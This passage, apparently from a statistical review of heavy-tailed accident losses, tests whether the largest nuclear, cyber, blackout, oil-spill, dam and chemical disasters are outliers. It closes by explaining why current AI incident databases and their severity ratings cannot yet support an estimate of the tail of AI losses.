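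*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) repeats the analysis with several other tests. An inward test starts with the largest event, removes it if it is an outlier, and moves on to the next largest. It can miss outliers of similar size because none stands out from the others, a problem called masking. An outward test starts with the smallest suspected outlier and works up, which reduces masking but requires a stricter standard at each step. A third test uses the gaps between events that are next to each other in size. The table gives p-values for the radiation data.

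| Test | 15 largest releases | 20 largest releases |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Outward | 0.015 (needs to be below 0.03) | 0.67 |
| Inward | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Gaps | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Wheatley and Sornette rely on the mixture test because it is the best at detecting clusters of outliers. In their simulations of 15 events with a tight group of three outliers, it detected outliers 93% of the time, compared with about 42% for the outward tests and 4% for the inward test. But it also raises too many false alarms. It found outliers in 16% of 15-event samples that had none, when the intended rate was 10%. The two papers also report different p-values, 0.04 and 0.01, for the same fitted mixture and the same 15 events, so neither p-value is very reliable.

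### How strong is the radiation result?

The number of large releases is weak evidence on its own. If the true rate r is 0.42, one standard error below the estimate, 3.4 of the 15 events should exceed magnitude 7, so the observed four are unsurprising. Their tight clustering is harder to explain with a lower rate, which would also spread the large releases over a wider range. With r = 0.42, four releases above 7 would all stay below 8 only about 1% of the time.

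However, Wheatley and colleagues chose the cluster after seeing the plot. A p-value of 0.04 is correct only if they would have tested for the same pattern whatever the data looked like. Fifteen points can form many kinds of pattern, such as one giant event, two groups or a gap, and some will appear by chance.

The cluster also includes an accident at a military site, Kyshtym, and one whose magnitude is open to dispute, Three Mile Island. With r = 0.72, the chance that four or more of 15 events exceed magnitude 7 is about 3%. Without Three Mile Island, the chance that three or more of 14 do so is about 10%.

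### Dollar losses

The evidence from dollar losses is weaker. Wheatley and colleagues tested whether the three costliest accidents after 1980 (Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga) were outliers, using thresholds from $20 million to $300 million. Most p-values were around 0.09 to 0.11. They found this suggestive, but the largest losses still seemed to follow a straight line on the logarithmic plot, and they kept a Pareto model for their main estimates.

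Wheatley and Sornette were more confident, concluding that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings. Several of their tests, using between 8 and 19 of the largest losses, rejected a pure power law at the 10% level. With the 20 largest losses, though, their outward test found no outliers. Tsuruga's place among the dragon-kings is also doubtful because its cost is uncertain.

The gaps test is simple enough to apply by hand to the 15 costliest events used earlier. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the logarithms of the three largest costs in billions of dollars. The share of the summed logarithms that comes from the gap between the top two events and the third is

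g = (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃) / Σx

For 15 losses from a pure power law, the probability of a share at least this large is

p = (1 − g)^14 + 14g(1 − g)^13

The value of α cancels out, so the analyst does not need to know it. For the published list, g = (5.56 + 5.11 − 5.48)/20.69 = 0.25 and p = 0.10. With Chernobyl at $32.1 billion instead of $259 billion, g falls to 0.17 and p rises to 0.30. Chernobyl and Fukushima are therefore not clearly too large for the power law, and the result depends heavily on Chernobyl's disputed cost.

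### A heavier tail instead of a separate class

Large events can also look like outliers because the analyst has fitted too thin a tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimated α = 0.4 for the five costliest accidents after 1980, with a standard error of 0.19. That is lower than the 0.55 for all the later losses, but the difference is smaller than the standard error. If α is 0.4 at the top, 16% of accidents above $1.1 billion will exceed $100 billion even without any dragon-kings, twice the 8% expected if α is 0.55.

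In *Black swans or dragon kings?*, Janczura and Weron (2011) studied insurance losses from US catastrophes between 1990 and 2004, including Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the September 11 attacks. Two of these three losses looked like outliers against a Pareto distribution fitted to the whole dataset. They then fitted a power law only to the tail, leaving out the top 1% so that the possible outliers could not influence the fit. The exponent was 0.97, about half the earlier estimate, and all three losses fell within the 95% confidence limits. They concluded that "dragon kings are a model dependent feature".

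Wheatley and Sornette acknowledge this problem and measured it by simulating samples of 30 values from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the exponential. A standard test failed to reject the exponential about half the time. Analysts who then used the exponential as their baseline would have found false outliers in 30% to 50% of samples, instead of the intended 10%. The tests apply to the logarithms of losses, so the same error arises when real losses have a tail slightly heavier than a power law. They advise repeating the test on smaller and smaller sets of the largest losses and accepting an outlier only if the result is consistent.

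A heavier tail explains the dollar losses well but the tight cluster of radiation releases poorly. The worst releases may be similar in size partly because each site holds a finite amount of radioactive material, which limits how much can escape.

### When a limit cuts the tail off

The usual way to add an upper limit H to a Pareto distribution is truncation: remove everything above H and rescale the rest. The survival function becomes

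S(x) = [ (L/x)^α − (L/H)^α ] / [ 1 − (L/H)^α ]

where L is the minimum loss. Far below H this is almost the same as an ordinary power law. Near H it bends down and reaches zero.

*Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes, 2015) calls truncation, or an upper limit on the losses, "rough" if it visibly bends the curve and "light" if it does not. In the paper's record of 124 earthquakes that each killed at least 1,000 people, the curve bends down at the top. For the deadliest 21 or so, the ordinary estimator gives α = 0.90, while the truncated model gives α = 0.43, which indicates a heavier tail. An analyst who overlooks a visible limit may mistake the bend for a lighter tail.

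They also describe a test for truncation. Given n losses above a threshold u and a largest loss x_max, an unlimited power law predicts that

E = n (u/x_max)^α

losses should have exceeded x_max. None did, and the probability of that is about e^(−E). A small value suggests a limit. For the 15 costliest nuclear events, E = 15 × (1/259)^0.73 = 0.26, so the probability is 0.77. The list gives no sign of a limit, which agrees with Wheatley and colleagues' observation that losses do not pile up at any maximum.

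### Why the data cannot reveal a distant limit

A high p-value in that test does not rule out a limit on losses. Suppose that α is 0.73 and the limit is exactly $259 billion, the cost of Chernobyl. The 15 observed losses are then only 1.3 times as probable as they would be with no limit. If the limit is ten times higher, the ratio falls to 1.05. No statistical method can extract much information from a difference that small. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, reach the same conclusion about epidemics. An epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, but far below that limit the bounded and unbounded curves look the same.

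Seismologists have studied this problem because they want to know the largest earthquake a region can produce. Their mathematics applies directly to Pareto losses, because the logarithms of those losses follow an exponential distribution, as earthquake magnitudes do. In *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014) calculated how many earthquakes it would take to test a proposed maximum against having no maximum. With a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the maximum and a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly keeping it, the test needs about 90 earthquakes within one unit of magnitude of the proposed maximum. Even Japan's record, which has 180 earthquakes between magnitudes 7 and 9 since 684, is too short.

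For nuclear losses with α = 0.73, testing whether losses have an upper limit would require about 90 accidents within a factor of 23 of that limit. If the limit were $1 trillion, each of those accidents would have to cost more than $43 billion, and only two have.

Researchers sometimes publish estimates of a maximum. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) compares several methods for the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. The methods' best estimates range only from magnitude 3.70 to 3.78, but their 90% upper bounds range from 3.98 to 4.50, a sixfold difference in energy. The limit can therefore be very uncertain even when the best estimates agree.

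Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2010) point out in *What can be learned about the maximum magnitude from historic earthquake data?* that assuming a highest possible value for the limit makes the calculation work, but the answer then depends on that assumption. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009) suggests instead estimating the largest event in a stated future period, such as the next 50 years. This estimate is more stable and often closer to what a planner needs.

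### The shadow mean

If losses certainly have an upper limit, the analyst can take it from outside the data, for example from the world's population or the value of property near a plant. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) use such a limit to calculate a finite mean for losses that appear to have an infinite one. They call it the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

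Their method avoids the sudden cliff that truncation creates at H. They first transform every loss y above the threshold L into

z = L − H ln[ (H − y)/(H − L) ]

This barely changes ordinary losses but stretches those near the limit towards infinity. With L = $1 billion and H = $10 trillion, a loss of $100 billion becomes $100.5 billion, while a loss of $9 trillion becomes $23 trillion. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them, with α = 1/ξ and scale β. Reversing the transformation gives the mean of the original losses above L:

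mean = L + (H − L) e^c c^α Γ(1 − α, c), with c = αβ/H

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, available in most statistical software. For α below 1, this mean is finite but still grows with H.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years. They scaled the deaths to today's population and set H at 7.2 billion, the number of people alive in 2015. For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated α at about 0.63. The recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, but the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Putting their published values of α and β into the formula gives about 30 million, which is still well above the recorded average.

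The extra deaths come from wars larger than any in the record. The deadliest conflict killed about 19% of the people then alive, so the data do not show whether the same power law continues beyond that point. Calculating the shadow mean requires assuming that it does. The exact value of the limit, H, matters less, because raising it to 9 billion increases the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

For the 15 nuclear events, whose listed losses average $31 billion, the formula gives a mean of about $37 billion with α = 0.73 and an assumed limit of $10 trillion. Ordinary truncation at the same limit gives $30 billion. The mean therefore also depends on the shape of the curve near the limit, where no one has observed any losses.

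### What this means for prevention

If all accidents follow one power law, the worst differ from the rest only in how large they grew. Sornette and Ouillon note that many scientists consider such events unpredictable for this reason. If they are right, operators cannot tell in advance which small failure will become a disaster, so they have to prevent accidents of every size or make escalation less likely at every stage.

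If the largest events are dragon-kings, driven by a separate mechanism, they may produce warning signs, and engineers can try to stop accidents before that mechanism takes over. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that this happens at about magnitude 5 for radiation releases. Stronger barriers at that point could prevent the worst releases even if small accidents remained just as common.

But outliers are not always predictable. Wheatley and Sornette also found outliers among sudden falls in stock indices. The largest falls in American indices came during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to instability within the market. The largest falls in several European indices coincided with the London bombings of July 2005, and people could hardly have predicted those from earlier prices. Useful warnings are also possible when sizes follow a power law. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse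 was a warning for Three Mile Island, whatever the distribution of accident sizes.

Planners can sometimes reduce the largest possible loss even when they cannot estimate it, for example by building nuclear plants farther from large cities. Wheatley and colleagues point out that plants operate fairly close to New York and Zurich, and that losses could reach tens of trillions of dollars if an accident made such a city uninhabitable. A cap in an insurance contract limits only what the insurer pays, and governments and the public bear the rest.

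## Which other technologies have heavy-tailed losses

Like nuclear accidents, data breaches, blackouts, oil spills, dam failures and chemical accidents have heavy-tailed losses, with a few events accounting for much of the recorded harm. Deaths in airliner crashes don't follow this pattern, because the size of the aircraft limits them.

| Technology | Unit of loss | Record | Fitted shape | Largest event's share | What limits one event |
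|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Dollars | 15 costliest events | α = 0.73 | 55% | No limit visible in the data |
| Data breaches | Records exposed | 6,822 US breaches, 2005–2019 | α ≈ 0.5 | about 29% | Records that one organisation holds |
| Cyber losses | Dollars | 2,659 losses above $100,000 | α = 1.06 | about 10% | Number of firms with the same software or supplier |
| Blackouts | Customers | 211 US blackouts, 1984–2002 | α = 1.3, or lognormal | 14% | Extent of the connected grid |
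| Tanker oil spills | Tonnes | about 60 spills in the 2010s | No fit | about 70% | Cargo of the ship |
| Dam failures | Deaths | 10 accidents, 1969–2000 | Too few to fit | 87% | People living downstream |
| Chemical accidents | Deaths | 6 well-known accidents | Too few to fit | 80% | People within reach of the gas or blast |
| Airliner crashes | Deaths | Accidents since 1970 | Bounded | about 1% | People on board |

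The largest event's share of total losses falls as a record gets longer, so the shares need a baseline for comparison. If losses were exponentially distributed, the worst of 6 events would account for 41% of the total on average, the worst of 10 for 29%, the worst of 60 for 8%, and the worst of 211 for 3%. For every technology in the table except airliners, the largest event's share is about twice its baseline or more.

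### Data breaches

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 personal data breaches between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. They measured each breach by the number of identities exposed. The largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The frequency of breaches rose sharply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes hardly changed. It was also similar for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions.

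In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 US data breaches since 2005 and preferred the lognormal, the only one that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject (p = 0.21). The conflict with Maillart and Sornette's earlier result is smaller than it seems, because Maillart and Sornette fitted only the tail, whereas Edwards and colleagues tested each curve against breaches of every size, and the two fitted tails are indistinguishable. The lognormal also fits less well above 1 million records, where the choice of curve matters most.

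Later breaches give a rough test of the lognormal. The model of Edwards and colleagues gave a 16% chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records in the three years from September 2015. In that time Yahoo disclosed two such breaches, one of which involved nearly 3 billion accounts, and the credit bureau Equifax disclosed another. Even if the Yahoo breaches count as one, the model implies only about a 1.4% chance of two or more. Either the model's tail was too thin or breaches had become larger or more common since its data ended.

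More recent estimates of α are lower. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) puts it at about 0.5 for records breached and cites a figure of 0.37 from *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015).

Maillart and Sornette suggest that the tail is heavy because a few organisations hold a huge share of the data. They found that the largest breaches at organisations of a given size grew roughly as the number of employees to the power of 1.3. The sizes of organisations follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. Together, these two relationships imply that the maximum losses follow a power law with α = 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is close to the α they measured for actual breaches. They infer that once attackers are inside, stealing a large number of identities takes little more effort than stealing a few.

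The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Maillart and Sornette based the size effect on 269 universities and 105 listed companies. In a preliminary check of US universities, Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between enrolment and breach size. A limit on the worst breach could exist without much correlation across ordinary breaches, but their result is a reason for caution.

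### Cyber losses in dollars

The number of records exposed in a data breach is a poor guide to its cost. Edwards and colleagues compare two cost models. In one, each record costs $201, and in the other, the total cost grows as the number of records to the power of 0.76. For a breach of 80 million records, the size of the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem, the first model gives $16 billion and the second about $2.1 billion.

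The second model also makes the tail lighter. If cost grows as the number of records to the power of 0.76, the α for dollars is the α for records divided by 0.76. An α of 0.5 for records becomes 0.66 for dollars, and 0.7 becomes 0.92.

Direct estimates for dollar losses are a little higher than this. Eling and colleagues found α = 0.78 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.88) in a commercial database from the firm Advisen, and 1.06 (0.88 to 1.24) in a database of operational losses from the software company SAS. The Advisen estimate implies an infinite mean, while the SAS estimate leaves open whether the mean is finite. The largest SAS loss, at more than $10 billion, was a money-laundering case at the Bank of China in 2005. Many people would not call that a cyber incident, but Eling and colleagues identified cyber events by searching loss descriptions for relevant words.

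A study of complaints to the French police, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), concludes that the expected loss is finite. The disagreement may come partly from which victims each dataset includes. Advisen collects cases from news reports, courts and regulators, so it is more likely to include large losses at large companies.

A single distribution may also be the wrong model for cyber losses. Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, identified 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 operational losses. None of the five standard distributions they tried fitted the cyber losses adequately. The best fit used a simpler distribution below a threshold and a generalized Pareto distribution above it. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, call the smaller losses "cyber risks of daily life" and the larger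 ones "extreme cyber risks".

A single cyber loss can account for most of a sector's total. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, list 668 losses in the information sector, with a median of about $38,000 and a mean of $12 million. One loss of $5 billion makes up about 62% of that sector's total. It is probably the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 fine on Facebook, which was the same size. In professional services, one loss of $4 billion makes up about 53% of the total.

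Peters and colleagues doubt that organisations bore all of the largest reported losses, so they also estimated α with methods that trim those losses from the record. The estimates varied greatly with the amount of trimming, and the resulting insurance prices ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable. Trimming makes sense if a figure is wrong, but if the loss was real, it removes the best evidence about the tail.

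If different kinds of attack are pooled, α could also change whenever one criminal group replaces another, even if no group changes its behaviour. Ramjee and Leverett (2025), in *From ransoms to ruin*, found that ransom payments follow different distributions for different strains of ransomware, the malicious software that attackers use for extortion. An earlier study that Leverett worked on found power-law tails with no stable mean and attributed the power law's good fit to a mixture of several groups of payments.

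### Cyber events with many victims

The largest cyber losses may come from events that hit many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year, because the claims did not give reliable total losses. All four events known to have cost about $1 billion or more ranked in the top ten.

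The sizes fitted a power law with α = 0.74 (p = 0.52), so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues chose the power law because they wanted a worst case.

They then estimated how often far larger events would happen, using as a reference the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, which had the most victims in their data. They expect an event 100 times as large, costing perhaps $200 billion, about once every 206 years. That figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and probably too long. It averages the results from 10,000 resampled datasets, and the few that happen to have thin tails give enormous return periods that pull the average up. If a MOVEit-sized event happens every 4.2 years and α is 0.74, the return period for the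 larger event would be about 127 years.

The historical record also casts doubt on the model, which predicts an event ten times as large as MOVEit about once every 28 years. An earlier list of cyber catastrophes has nine events of at least $10 billion in the 28 years since 1998, which would be nearly impossible at that rate. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in that list date from 1998 to 2004, when computer worms spread widely, and that only one event since 2005 cost ten times as much as the largest recent one. Their estimate is reasonable if the era of widespread worms is over, but five years of claims cannot show whether it is.

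### Blackouts

A blackout can grow when a transmission line fails and its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. In August 2003, a cascade that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Carreras, Dobson and colleagues analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. They found power-law tails with α between roughly 0.3 and 1, depending on whether they measured energy lost, power lost or customers affected. Clauset and colleagues' estimate for US blackouts from 1984 to 2002, discussed earlier, is higher at 1.3, but those data do not clearly favour a power law.

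The largest blackout in that record affected 7.5 million customers, or 14% of the total. The 2003 blackout, a year after the record ended, was much larger, although counts of customers and people aren't directly comparable, because a utility's "customer" is usually a household or business with more than one person.

Carreras and Dobson theorize that blackouts of all sizes occur because power grids stay near the point where failures can spread a long way. In their account, demand grows and pushes a grid closer to its limits, a blackout prompts the operators to strengthen it, and demand then catches up again. Measures that prevented small blackouts sometimes made large ones more frequent in their simulations. The simulations produce a heavy tail similar to the real one, but other models would too, so the match is weak evidence for the theory.

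The boundary of a synchronised grid is a natural limit on how far a blackout can spread. Québec was almost unaffected by the 2003 blackout because its grid connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not pass on disturbances the way alternating-current links do.

### Oil spills

Among tanker spills of at least 7 tonnes recorded by ITOPF, the tanker industry's pollution federation, 10 of the 358 in the 1990s accounted for 73% of the oil lost, and 10 of the 181 in the 2000s accounted for 75%. A Pareto distribution with α of about 1.1 would give similar shares in an infinitely large sample, but so could a lognormal. In the 2010s, most of the oil spilled came from one ship, the *Sanchi*, which sank off China in 2018.

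A tanker cannot spill more than it carries, so the heavy tail of spill sizes has an upper limit that engineers know in advance and don't need to estimate from the data. The largest tanker spill, from the *Atlantic Empress* in 1979, was 287,000 tonnes, close to a full load for a very large ship.

An oil well can release more oil than a tanker can carry. The US government estimates that the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 released 4.9 million barrels, or about 670,000 tonnes, over 87 days. An analyst who had fitted a distribution to tanker spills and applied its limit to the whole oil industry would have ruled out a spill of that size.

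The limit on volume is also a poor guide to cost. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil in 1989, far less than the largest tanker spills, but the spill was on the coast of Alaska and the clean-up cost around $2 billion.

### Banqiao and Bhopal

In August 1975, a typhoon brought extreme rain to Henan province in China. The Banqiao and Shimantan dams failed, along with about 60 others, many of them smaller. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre that keeps a database of severe energy accidents, puts the death toll at 26,000. Estimates that include deaths from the famine and disease that followed are several times higher.

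The institute counted ten hydropower accidents between 1969 and 2000 that each killed at least five people in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They killed 29,924 people in total, and Banqiao and Shimantan, counted as one accident, account for 87% of those deaths. If deaths per accident followed an exponential distribution, the chance that one of ten accidents would cause so large a share of the deaths would be about 1 in 10 million.

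Excluding the disaster cuts hydropower's death rate outside the OECD from about 10.3 to 1.35 per gigawatt-year of electricity, or from 17 times the rate for coal to about twice. The average toll per accident falls from about 3,000 deaths to 440. These figures cover only severe accidents, so they leave out deaths from air pollution. Within the OECD, the institute counted one hydropower accident, which killed 14 people.

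The deadliest chemical accident has a similar effect. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, into crowded neighbourhoods. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and some later estimates exceed 15,000.

For illustration, Bhopal accounts for 80% of the total deaths from six well-known accidents since 1970. The other five are Flixborough in England (28 deaths), San Juanico in Mexico (about 500), Toulouse (31), Tianjin (173) and Beirut (218). If the six tolls came from an exponential distribution, the chance that the largest would make up at least 80% of the total would be about 1 in 500. Without Bhopal, San Juanico has the largest share, at 53%, and the chance of a share at least that large is 25%, so the strong evidence against a thin tail depends on Bhopal alone. The list is too selective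 to support an estimate of α, since accidents become well known partly because they kill many people.

An analyst might still have a good reason to exclude such a disaster. Banqiao is weak evidence about a modern dam with a larger spillway and a working warning system, and its builders intended it largely for flood control, so it is debatable whether all the deaths should be attributed to hydropower. But the reason has to be based on how the accident happened. Excluding Banqiao because it is far larger than the rest assumes that the tail is thin, which is what the analyst is supposed to be testing.

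### Airliner crashes

An airliner crash usually kills only people on board. The deadliest crash of a single aircraft, Japan Air Lines Flight 123 in 1985, killed 520. The deadliest aviation accident, a runway collision between two Boeing 747s in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583, only 12% more. A larger aircraft could raise the record, but its seating capacity would limit the increase.

Airliner crashes are largely independent of one another, so a safety regulator can estimate the average death toll well from a modest record. They are no longer independent when aircraft share a fault. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

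The number of seats limits the deaths in any one crash, and neither 737 MAX crash exceeded that limit, but the fault they shared meant that a single design mistake could cause more crashes. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that there could be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. That would mean about 2,600 deaths if each crash killed as many people as the average of the first two. After the second crash, regulators grounded every 737 MAX in the world, which limited the deaths but helped to bring Boeing's costs to around $20 billion. A manufacturer's loss from a design fault grows with the number of aircraft it has sold.

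The number of seats on an aircraft limits deaths only when the people at risk are mainly those on board, and deliberate misuse can remove that limit. On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew three of the four aircraft they had seized into large occupied buildings. The attacks killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers, and 2,731 of them were on the ground.

Earlier hijackings gave little warning of this, because most hijackers wanted money, passage to another country or the release of prisoners, so they had reason to keep the passengers alive. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result for attacks on infrastructure that many firms share. In its model, attackers who seek profit cause losses up to a fixed limit, while those who seek harm cause a much larger loss. Suppose that 1 attack in 1,000 is intended to cause harm and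 costs $100 billion, and that the others never cost more than $1 billion. The worst 0.1% of attacks then cost $100 billion on average, regardless of the losses from profit-seeking attacks. But there is a 61% chance that a record of 500 attacks would include none that were intended to cause harm.

The result follows almost directly from assuming two such kinds of attacker, so it doesn't show how common the harmful kind is. It does explain why estimates based on a record of mostly theft and extortion could badly understate sabotage, and a longer record of theft would not help much.

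### What goes with each shape

The airliner case suggests two conditions for a thin tail. Something physical has to limit the loss from each accident, and one accident must not make others more likely. If the units share a fault, their combined loss can be very large even when each single loss is limited. Limited losses can also vary widely in size, as with oil tankers. Most spills are tiny compared with a full cargo, so their tail is heavy over most of its range and then stops at that limit.

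Heavy tails seem to occur where failures spread, many users share components, or people or valuables are concentrated in one place. The evidence for spreading is strongest for blackouts, where investigators can reconstruct the order in which lines failed. This evidence fits the cascade model described earlier, in which a power law appears if each stage adds more damage than the last. For cyber losses, the evidence comes more from simulation. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) treats an attack like an epidemic among an insurer's clients and finds that the right tail of daily losses thickens as the outbreak becomes more severe. The simulation cannot show how contagious real attacks are.

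People can also interrupt a cascade. Henderson and colleagues mention the NotPetya attack of 2017, when companies that heard about it switched off their computers before it reached them. If such reactions become stronger as an event grows, the tail will bend downwards before losses reach any physical limit. Henderson and colleagues' claims data are compatible with such a bend, but too sparse to confirm it.

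The four costliest events in the claims data suggest that shared components can lead to extreme losses. Each began at one supplier and disrupted its customers: MOVEit, the payment processor Change Healthcare, the car-dealer software firm CDK Global, and the security company CrowdStrike. In *The drivers of cyber risk*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 cyber events and found higher costs when an incident affected several organisations at once. They also found that firms using cloud services had lower costs, especially in smaller incidents, but they expect dependence on a few cloud providers to increase the risk of extreme losses. If that forecast is right, sharing a good supplier reduces ordinary losses but makes extreme losses more likely.

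Concentrated exposure clearly mattered at Bhopal and Banqiao, since the same gas or water would have killed few people in a sparsely populated area. It is harder to say how much concentrated exposure explains the shape of a whole loss distribution. Maillart and Sornette's account of data breaches is the most specific attempt at an answer, but it depends on the size effect that Edwards and colleagues did not find among universities.

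How strongly a system's parts are connected may also determine which kind of heavy tail appears. In the sliding-block simulation described earlier, stiff springs produced dragon-kings. Sornette and Ouillon cite a diagram that predicts when dragon-kings occur, based on how strongly the parts interact and how much they differ. A grid or software market with many identical, tightly linked parts would then be especially dangerous. But nobody has measured both quantities across the technologies in the table, so real systems can't yet be placed on the diagram.

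These conditions are also hard to separate because they often occur together. For example, a popular software supplier is a shared component, concentrates customers' data in one place, and gives an attack a path from one firm to the next. Anyone who looks for causes after seeing the largest disasters will find some of these features in nearly all of them. A fairer test would classify many technologies by their connections, shared parts and exposure before looking at their losses, and include systems that have all three but have not yet had a disaster.

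## What the records of AI incidents can and cannot show

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a tail fit for AI losses. The obstacle is that hardly any recorded incidents come with a loss amount, not that there are too few incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *How is AI harming us?*, counts about 1,600 in the AI Incident Database alone, more than the ETH Zurich nuclear collection had in 2021. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, notes that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact dollar costs.

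Two analyses come close to the question but do not answer it. The blogger sacredloopjason ran tail tests on the incident logs of AI infrastructure providers, but those logs record service disruptions, not losses in dollars or deaths. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its loss scenarios for AI agents with public cyber incidents, but only to check that the kinds and sizes of loss are plausible. It does not estimate how often AI agents cause claims.

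### How three databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects news reports that members of the public submit and editors review. Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that an entry needs only an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. They counted 962 incidents in March 2025, each with 1 to 58 news reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports 1,366 incidents a year later.

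Daniel Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, does much of the collecting. The database credits him with adding 902 new incidents, so the number recorded each year depends partly on how much time he has.

The database could have recorded costs. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) annotated 100 early incidents on a form with a field for total financial cost, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. They classed 46 as negligible and 6 as severe, and 8 involved deaths. CSET later applied a stricter definition of AI harm, which many entries do not meet. In the information and communication sector, 59 of 82 annotated incidents met it, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

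The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then picks out the AI incidents, and the OECD sorts them by severity, type of harm and sector.

The grouping can fail and leave one event with several entries. The monitor has at least three for the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran: *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* and *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War*. Counting them as separate events would make the tail look too heavy, as counting Fukushima as three accidents did.

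The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity ratings to the AIID's incidents, so it isn't an independent record. A language model reads the news reports and rates each incident from "negligible" to "catastrophic" on 13 kinds of harm. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. The ratings leave out harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs.

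### Why severity ratings cannot give a tail exponent

The estimator of α averages the logarithms of x/u, so it requires data on how many times larger one loss is than another, and a rating gives only their order. If each level of a five-level scale is one-fifth as common as the level below it, the shape of the tail depends entirely on how much the loss increases from one level to the next.

| One step up the scale means | Tail |
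|---|---|
| A fixed extra amount, such as $10 million | Exponential (thin) |
| Twice the loss | Power law, α = 2.3 |
| Ten times the loss | Power law, α = 0.70 |
| A hundred times the loss | Power law, α = 0.35 |

The top level also groups all the largest losses together, which hides how much they differ from one another. An analyst needs that information most when studying a tail.

Attaching dollar amounts to the levels would help in principle. MIT FutureTech did this for a closely related scale in a survey of experts. Level 2 covers financial losses from $10,000 to $1 million, level 3 up to $100 million and level 4 up to $10 billion. Level 5 starts at $100 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. For physical harm, level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4 covers mass casualties up to a million deaths.

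The tracker's ratings do not fit these bands. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were rated 1 for direct financial harm and 10 were rated 5, so at most 332 were rated 2 or above. If level 2 starts at $10,000 and level 5 at $100 billion, those counts imply an α of about 0.22, far below any estimate for nuclear accidents. They also imply that ten separate AI incidents each cost at least $100 billion, which did not happen. Either the tracker's levels mean something else, or the language model rated some incidents much too high.

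Errors in severity ratings are common enough to matter. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot-checks that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which AIID curators often gave the same incident different ratings.

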